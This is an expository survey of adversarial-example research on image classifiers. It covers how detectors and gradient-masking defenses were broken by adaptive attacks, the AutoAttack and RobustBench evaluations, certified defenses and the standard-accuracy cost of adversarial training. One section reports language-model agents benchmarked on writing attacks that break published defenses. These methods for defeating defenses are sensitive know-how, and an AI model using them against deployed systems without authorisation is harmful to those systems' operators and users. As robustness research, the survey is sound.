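Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. A defense that gave the same robustness without this loss would show that the loss is avoidable. Researchers have announced many alternatives, some with almost no loss of standard accuracy, but most failed as soon as someone else designed an attack for that specific defense. The original tests were flawed, but the networks that failed also differ from those that held up in a way that is relevant to how much accuracy is lost in making a network robust.

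### Detecting adversarial examples

A defense can try to detect adversarial examples and refuse to classify them, instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST.

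One detector was an MNIST network trained to put adversarial examples in an eleventh class, alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made for an unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the protected network directly and succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 length of their changes to the images was 2.26, only slightly more than the 2.05 needed without the detector.

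The best detector classified each picture many times with random units of the network switched off, and flagged pictures whose answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack designed to evade it. A better attack, which looked for changes that fooled many of the thinned-out networks at once, succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly good defense. On CIFAR-10, the detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times as long. Their average length was 1.1, about twice the budget of 0.5 that later became usual, but people still could not see them.

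### Hidden gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network can look robust because its gradient is useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

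The table gives some of the robust accuracies for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defense | Dataset | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Moving the picture toward a more probable one (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

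The coarse encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of yes-or-no answers, such as whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A small enough change in a pixel usually alters none of the answers, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged. However, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.031. If the thresholds are 0.1 apart and pixel values are spread evenly, that is enough to push about 63% of the values across a threshold. Athalye and colleagues recovered a useful direction for the attack by treating the jump at each threshold as a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient.

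Random resizing also hides the gradient, because the gradient for one random size and position can be a poor guide to the next. An attack that uses a single draw may therefore fail when the network draws again. The designers had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced the accuracy to zero.

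PixelDefend uses an image generator to replace the input with a similar but more probable image. This takes so many successive calculations that the gradient shrinks or explodes when propagated back through them. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by using an approximate gradient for that stage.

A careful evaluation can detect signs of hidden gradients. An attack with several steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can see the network's weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. An attack that can change the image without limit should reduce accuracy to zero. The original results for the coarse encoding included a sign of hidden gradients. Changes computed for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

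The two defenses that did not hide their gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robust accuracy claimed for either. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 47%, compared with 30% for a network that combined adversarial training with coarse encoding. The combined network was trained against an attack too weak to find the worst changes, so the extra defense made the training less effective.

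### Attacks that do not fit the defense

The obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defenses with full knowledge of how they worked. By 2020 nearly all of them did so, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected, using existing techniques. Many of the designers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defense, without working out what breaking their own defense required.

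ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers tested it with an attack that restarted many times but used only one random deletion pattern for each gradient. With that attack, Tramèr and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 35%, or 50% for a version with adversarial training. When they averaged each gradient over 40 patterns, these figures fell to 15% and 32%. The same type of network had a robust accuracy of more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

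Another defense failed even though it had usable gradients and no randomness. It gives each class a separate detector and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class returns a low score. An attacker therefore needs a picture that gets both a wrong label, such as "dog", and a high score from the dog detector. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest detector score among the wrong classes. This could produce a picture that the classifier labeled "dog" but only the frog detector accepted, which the defense would still reject. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, attacking the classifier and that class's detector together. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

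Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. They concluded that nobody can automate attacks of this sort, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test cannot replace an attack designed for the defense, but it can catch many errors cheaply and make results comparable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together such a test and named it AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

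- Two versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, and they differ in the loss they maximize.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

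The two gradient attacks use different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy, can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and its gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the first class 87%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it reduces the other two probabilities to less than 10⁻⁸⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so an attack that follows cross-entropy has no direction to move in, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

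Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another. With z_y for the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores,

loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the scores 5, 3 and 1, this loss is −2/4, or −0.5, and multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy against the attack using cross-entropy, but 0% against the attack using this loss.

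Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For the 49 deterministic networks, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One MNIST network fell from 64% to 0%. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, despite three years of improvements in attacks.

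The same researchers and others then founded RobustBench, the public leaderboard that supplies most of the robust accuracies in current use. It scores every network with AutoAttack, and its rules exclude networks that have mostly zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimization on each input, because a fixed test is unreliable for them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by 2022. RobustBench also lists the best known estimate next to each AutoAttack score, so a stronger attack can correct the entry. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

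### Which claims failed

Croce and Hein found large errors in claimed robust accuracy more often among accurate networks than among inaccurate ones, which suggests that bad measurement affected the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They tested 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. All seven with a standard accuracy of about 90% or more lost at least 15 points of their claimed robust accuracy, while all but two of the other 18 lost less than 6 points.

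| Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy claimed | Robust accuracy with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| 91.5% | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| 92.8% | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

According to the original papers, five of these seven networks were both more accurate and more robust than the one trained by Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.1% standard accuracy, so they seemed to have avoided most of the trade-off. The re-evaluation found all seven less robust than that network, and among the seven, higher accuracy generally went with lower robustness.

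A likely reason is that a network loses accuracy only if training forces it to stop using fragile features. When the training attack is weak, the network keeps those features and its standard accuracy stays high. If the evaluation attack is also weak, it misses the fragility. Publication selection probably adds to the pattern, because results that appear to beat adversarial training on both accuracy and robustness are attractive to publish, and mistakes can produce them.

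No single broken defense bears on the trade-off theorems, but together they remove what would have been the best evidence that robustness need not lower standard accuracy. In 2020, no network in this study had both more than 90% standard accuracy and more than 37% robust accuracy at this budget. This result reflects the methods and training data of the time, and the same results give reason to doubt that it is a law. Among the networks whose claims held up, the one with the highest robust accuracy (59.5%) also had the highest standard accuracy (89.7%). It had trained on additional images, and because it did better on both measures, the other networks were below any limit that a trade-off sets.

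The pattern also depends on the budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, two CIFAR-10 networks had standard accuracies of about 91% and robust accuracies of 73% and 69%, and AutoAttack lowered their claimed robust accuracies by less than a point. The pattern is also weaker among networks that use randomness. Two of these had standard accuracies of 85% and 87%, and their claimed robust accuracies fell by more than 20 points.

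Lower accuracy does not by itself make a network robust. To disrupt gradients, one network used an activation function that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. Its standard accuracy was only 79.3%, and its claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5%. FAB, an attack that needs gradients, failed on every picture, but Square Attack, which doesn't need them, reduced the network's accuracy to 20.4%.

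### Defenses since 2024

Newer defenses have repeated the same mistakes. Sabre, which filters adversarial noise out of the input, was published at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini found that a bug in the evaluation code had hidden the gradients, and correcting one line brought Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. "Ensemble everything everywhere", also from 2024, combines the answers of several layers of a network on noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) lowered its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 0.1% on CIFAR-100. The defense's randomness and its way of combining answers had obscured the gradients.

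Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then has an image generator remove it, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears along with the noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this defense failed once the attack computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. It still failed when it took a majority vote over several purified copies.

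Established methods need checking too. According to Talluri, a 2025 study found that TRADES can hide gradients under some training settings, and another attack gave lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack for 16 of 20 defended models. Published robust accuracies for adversarially trained networks may therefore be somewhat too high, though nothing suggests errors as large as those for the broken defenses.

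### Can language models break defenses?

Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate such attacks became testable once language models could write and run code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed more than 600,000 research papers down to 46 defense papers whose code they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, real ideas rewritten as clean exercises. A language model receives the code and 1,000 pictures and has to return altered pictures within the usual limit on changes. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on these pictures falls below half its standard accuracy.

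An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. The difficulty was largely in working with the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. The models tested broke none of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain.

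Results improved within months. The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports 79% and 30% for Claude Opus 4, and 87% and 37% for the best combination of agents. These scores date from mid-2025, and the much stronger agents of late 2026 could probably do far better. In *Claudini* (March 2026), AI agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 published methods for attacking language models. Language models are a different target from image classifiers, but the work is similar because the agent also writes an attack, measures its success and revises it.

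The benchmark measures the agents' performance, so the 37% figure doesn't estimate how many published defenses are weak. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses that human researchers have broken. Automation could still change the record, because anyone could then test a defense against a tailored attack before publishing it.

### Randomized smoothing

Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks. Randomized smoothing, which returns the network's most frequent answer on noisy copies of the picture, is the method that works with the widest range of networks. If the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives its top answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no ℓ2 change shorter than

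r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, as before. The formula requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure.

1. Suppose the top answer is "cat". The network assigns "cat" to some region of the space of pictures, and the noisy copies land in that region with probability p₁.
2. An attacker who changes the picture by a length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r.
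3. Of all regions with probability p₁, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to this movement can lose the most. In that worst case, the probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).
4. By the same argument, the probability of the runner-up rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ).
5. "Cat" remains the most frequent answer as long as the first of these exceeds the second, which is the condition on r above.

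Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a real network, so the method estimates cautious bounds on them by sampling, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p₁ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. Raising that limit to 3.8σ takes 100,000 copies, and therefore 100,000 runs of the network for each picture.

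The network has to recognize pictures under noise much larger than the adversarial changes covered by the guarantee. With σ = 0.25, the noise in a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 13.9, more than 14 times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, which is 0.95. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so the method has its own trade-off between standard accuracy and certified radius. Part of the lost accuracy comes from the method of proof, since a network could in principle resist short adversarial changes without tolerating such heavy noise.

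### Proofs from the network's structure

Other certificates use the network's weights. One is the Lipschitz certificate described earlier, which needs no sampling. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but they support fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each unit can take when every pixel varies within the budget. If the lowest possible score of the correct class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. The ranges are always valid but often too wide. For example, if two units both compute the same pixel value x, which lies between −ε and ε, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But the method treats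 the two units as independent and gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. These errors grow from layer to layer, so designers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow. Computing the ranges also takes more computation as the network gets larger.

On an easy dataset, the robust accuracy guaranteed by a proof can be close to the accuracy measured under attack. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Its standard accuracy was 98.4%.

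On photographs, proofs cover much smaller changes. The 62% that Prach and Lampert certified on CIFAR-10 was for an ℓ2 budget of only 0.14. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It used randomized smoothing with an image generator to remove the noise before classification, much as diffusion purification does. Purification alone lost its claimed robustness under better attacks, but no attack within the stated radius can lower a certified figure.

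That radius is small. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, which is 12 times the certified radius. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the radii from randomized smoothing as typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

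The low certified accuracies are weak evidence that the data force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They are only lower bounds on robust accuracy, since a network may resist every attack within a given perturbation budget even when no current method can certify that it does. They also combine the accuracy lost in making a network robust with the accuracy lost in making its robustness provable.

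### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues object that even a correct certificate does not make a classifier secure, because the certified answer can still be wrong. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, the altered picture can also have a certificate, which then guarantees the wrong answer.

Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because the attacker can skip the region where no successful change exists. A certificate also covers only the kind of change it is defined for, so a guarantee for small ℓ2 changes does not extend to rotating the image.

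These objections matter to someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular input without knowing its correct label. They matter much less for measuring robustness on a test set, where the labels are known and certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers. Software errors are the larger risk for those measurements. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks, so the validity of a published certificate also depends on the code that produced it.

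## The cost of adversarial training in standard accuracy

A robust network that labels 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly is 12.5 points less accurate than the best normal networks, which reach 99.5%. Papers on robust networks rarely give this comparison. In July 2026, Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The average loss on one benchmark can be 8 or 12 points, depending on the normal network used for comparison. Training on more pictures has reduced the loss considerably, while new training methods have mostly reduced it by a point or two.

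### Four points of comparison

Bunzel took the accuracies of normal networks from Papers with Code, an online collection of published results, and from the papers and software libraries that introduced each network design. The table gives the average accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the robust networks and four kinds of normal network.

| Benchmark | Networks | Best normal network | Best up to the same year | Median normal network | Same architecture |
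|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing adversarially trained networks with normal networks from the same year makes almost no difference to the gap in standard accuracy, because normal networks approached their present accuracy early. The best normal network had already reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Using the median normal network as the baseline instead of the best one matters mainly on ImageNet, where the median is 82.6% and the best result is 91.0%.

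Comparing a robust network with a normally trained one of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The best normally trained networks often have different designs, many more weights and huge additional training sets, so much of their lead in accuracy has nothing to do with robustness. But the trade-off theorems compare robust classifiers with the Bayes classifier, and a robust network that matched a normally trained one of the same architecture could still be much less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

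### Problems with the baselines

For 94 of the 184 matched networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a normal network of the same design and used the accuracy of a related one. For WideResNet-70-16, the large network mentioned earlier, the CIFAR-10 baseline of 95.34% comes from a smaller related network. The baseline for WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller, is 96.0%, so the substitution probably understates the large network's loss of accuracy. Even when the designs match exactly, the baseline depends on the normal network's training. The normal WideResNet-28-10 that Croce and colleagues list on RobustBench has an accuracy of 94.78%, below the 96.0% baseline.

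The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.5 is too large because of an error in the baselines. The leading network there has 75.13% standard accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 baseline for WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. A better estimate is −14.0, the average gap for the ten exact matches on CIFAR-100.

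Bunzel reports two networks that beat their baselines, but neither is good evidence that a network can be robust without losing standard accuracy. The ImageNet one, which leads by 0.39 points, is a normally trained ResNet-50 that RobustBench lists for reference, with 76.52% standard and 0% robust accuracy. Its baseline is another normally trained ResNet-50, with 76.13% standard accuracy. Bunzel's ImageNet averages include the reference network, and without it the average gap is −8.8 points instead of −8.5.

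The other network is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images against ℓ2 attacks. Its standard accuracy is 95.74%, 0.40 points above the approximate baseline. Two more ℓ2 networks on the leaderboard, with 95.54% and 95.51%, also exceed that baseline. None of the three reaches 96.0%, the accuracy of the normal WideResNet-28-10.

### Is the cost shrinking?

The most robust networks lose less standard accuracy than the average robust network. The ten most robust on each benchmark trail the best normal network in standard accuracy by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 5.7 with ℓ2 attacks, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Standard and robust accuracy tend to rise together on the leaderboard because larger networks and more training images improve both.

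The gap has also narrowed over time. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the average standard accuracy of robust networks rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 93.2% in 2023, then fell to 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.3% in 2024. These averages depend on which networks researchers submit, and the newer ImageNet networks have designs that are also more accurate with normal training.

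Comparing each robust ImageNet network with a normally trained network of the same design removes much of the effect of better designs. The three robust ResNet-50s, from 2019 and 2020, average 15.4 points below the normal one in standard accuracy. The other 26 robust networks, all but two of them from 2022 or later, average about 8 points below their baselines. The accuracy loss on ImageNet has therefore shrunk by more than better designs alone would explain.

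### Budget, classes and training pictures

RobustBench has many networks of the same design, so readers can compare budgets, datasets and training sets without changing the architecture. The table shows standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy for WideResNet-70-16.

| Extra training pictures | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 90.9% / 74.5% | 85.3% / 57.1% | 60.9% / 30.0% |
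| Additional photographs (2020) | 94.7% / 80.5% | 91.1% / 65.9% | 69.2% / 36.9% |
| Synthetic pictures (2023) | 95.5% / 85.0% | 93.3% / 70.7% | 75.2% / 42.7% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the networks in the first two rows, so the difference between those rows is mainly due to the added photographs. The third row also reflects three years of better methods. The ℓ∞ network for CIFAR-10 in that row used 50 million synthetic pictures, according to RobustBench.

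The loss of standard accuracy is measured against the normal WideResNet-28-10, which scores 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the loss falls from 5.1 to 0.5 points for ℓ2 attacks and from 10.7 to 2.8 points for ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 19.9 to 5.5 points. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the normal networks had no extra pictures. In the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues described earlier, unlabeled pictures also raised the accuracy of a normal network, by 1.2 points.

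The loss is larger under the ℓ∞ budget than under the ℓ2 budget in every row. It is also larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures of each. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, provide a third dataset that helps to separate these two differences. They adversarially trained one pretrained image transformer, ViT-B, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

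| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures per class | Normal accuracy | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 80.9% | 58.8% | 22.1 |

Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 but the same number of images per class, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on both. This suggests that the number of images per class matters more than the number of classes, though Tiny-ImageNet's images are also larger. The pattern is different when the loss is measured as a ratio of error rates. Adversarial training multiplied the error rate by 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the relative increase was largest on the easiest dataset.

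Standard accuracy should fall further as the perturbation budget grows, whether the cause is a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data or a shortage of data. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a larger budget lets an attacker reverse more of the weak features, and in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square of the budget. Both explanations can also account for the larger loss on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Telling a maple from an oak may depend on finer, more fragile details than telling a bird from a truck, and CIFAR-100 has fewer training examples per class.

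The effect of extra training images is more informative, because the accuracy loss should keep shrinking toward zero only if it comes from a shortage of data. It has kept shrinking so far, which fits the view of Yang and colleagues that much of the loss comes from poor generalization. At the ℓ2 budget, robust networks are now only slightly less accurate than normal networks of similar design. A conflict between robustness and accuracy could still keep robust networks below the 99.5% accuracy of the best normal ones, but no one has tested this by training a robust network with comparable data and size.

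### Mixing a robust and a normal classifier

One way to recover standard accuracy is to combine a robust network with a normal one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without training either network again. For each class, the mixture computes

(1 − α) · (normal network's probability) + α · (robust network's probability)

where α is at least ½. The method first replaces the normal network's probabilities with 1 for its preferred class and 0 for every other class. If the two networks disagree, the robust one then prevails only if its probability for its own answer exceeds its probability for the normal network's answer by more than (1 − α)/α.

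For example, if α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. Suppose the normal network predicts "dog", and the robust network assigns 85% to "cat" and 10% to "dog". The margin is 0.75, so the mixture predicts "cat". If the robust network instead assigns 50% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the margin is 0.20, so the mixture predicts "dog".

Combining a robust network with a normal one works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on an ordinary picture. Bai and colleagues strengthen this tendency by rescaling the robust network's scores for each picture to mean 0 and variance 1, pushing small scores toward zero, and raising the results to a power. This transformation has three adjustable numbers. They search 512 combinations for the one that lets the normal network correct the most mistakes while at least 98.5% (99% on ImageNet)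 of the robust network's correct answers under attack keep the required margin.

| Dataset | Robust network alone: standard / robust | Mixture: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

Bai and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, including to work around the steps that have no gradient. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.9 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. An earlier mixing method from the same group, which requires training an additional network, gained 10.0 points of standard accuracy on that dataset and lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy.

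The CIFAR-100 result shows that robustness did not require most of the mistakes that the mixture corrects. An image adds nothing to robust accuracy if the robust network misclassifies it or if an attack can make the network misclassify it. A classifier can use fragile features on such images without losing robust accuracy, as long as an attacker cannot make it use them on the other images too. The robust accuracy is 43%, so more than half of the test images are of this kind.

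However, the mixture does not make the normal network's extra accuracy robust. It also depends on having a good normal network, and part of the gain comes from the extra data used to train that network in these experiments. The mixture takes at least 25% more computing time than the robust network alone.

Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with TRADES, a training method whose parameter β sets how much weight robustness gets relative to accuracy. They mixed a TRADES network trained with β = 0 and one trained with β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the mixture balanced standard and robust accuracy better than single TRADES networks trained with intermediate values of β. Enlarging a TRADES network to the size of the whole mixture did not improve it, so the mixture's size does not explain its advantage.

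### Changing the definition of robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the cost to the loss that adversarial training minimizes. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for picture x, q(x) the network's probabilities, and D a measure of the difference between them. The usual robust error is the average of

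max over x′ near x of D( p(x), q(x′) )

The network's output for the altered picture x′ has to match the true class probabilities for the original picture x. If the true probabilities differ between x and an x′ within the perturbation budget, even a network that outputs them exactly for every picture has an error above zero, and an inaccurate network can have a lower error.

Suppose the input is a single number, the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at one point, and D is the squared difference. A network that outputs the correct label everywhere has an adversarial error of 1 for every input within ε of the switch, a region of width 2ε. A network that outputs 50% throughout that region has an adversarial error of only ¼, but over a region of width 4ε, because inputs up to 2ε from the switch can be perturbed into the 50% region. Its total adversarial error is half as large, although it does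 not classify the inputs near the switch.

Pang and colleagues compare the network's output on the altered image x′ with the true class probabilities for that image, p(x′), instead of those for the original, p(x). They call this measure self-consistent robust error (SCORE). A network that outputs the true probabilities for every image has an error of zero, so the most robust network is also the most accurate.

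Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimize SCORE indirectly. If D is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, then

|usual robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error at first also reduces the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below C, the lower limit begins to rise, because the network has become smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues observed this in a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, and suggest that it may help to explain robust overfitting.

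One change to adversarial training is to measure differences with squared error instead of the usual logarithmic measure. With this change and a million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.6% standard and 61.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 60.7% for an earlier network of the same design that was also trained with synthetic images. The larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 89.0% and 63.4% on CIFAR-10, and 65.6% and 33.1% on CIFAR-100. Most of the loss of standard accuracy therefore remained.

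The argument also assumes that labels change within the perturbation budget. If people give every allowed version of a photograph the same label, p(x′) equals p(x), C is zero and the two definitions agree. The redefinition can therefore explain a loss of accuracy on ambiguous pictures, but not on the clear photographs that make up most of these datasets.

### Training methods from 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised standard accuracy. Weakening them on all the other images greatly lowered robust accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weak attacks on the vulnerable images. It also mixes attacked versions of the same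 image and trains the network to give a correspondingly mixed answer.

On CIFAR-10, RAAT raised a ResNet-18's standard accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. For a WideResNet-28-10, standard accuracy stayed at 87.5% while robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. A normally trained ResNet-18 has 93.0% standard accuracy in Bunzel's data, so RAAT recovered less than a tenth of the standard accuracy that the ResNet-18 lost to adversarial training.

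The sparse fine-tuning method of Wang, Ding and Wang starts from a normally pretrained network and adjusts only the weights with the largest gradients under attack, about 5% of the candidates. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 82.6% standard and 41.6% robust accuracy with this method, compared with 85.0% and 41.2% when training adjusted all the weights. With the TRADES loss, the sparse method had higher standard accuracy (87.0% compared with 86.2%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (41.0% compared with 41.4%). Even so, its standard accuracy was far below the normal network's 96.3%, so unnecessary changes to the other weights are not the main cause of the loss.

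*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that loses much less standard accuracy. It trains a network on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked with several budgets. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had 94.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 89.0% at a budget of 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. Its standard accuracy was 6.7 points higher than that of the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in *Robust Alignment*, and its robust accuracy was 2.7 points lower, if the attacks in the two papers were equally strong.

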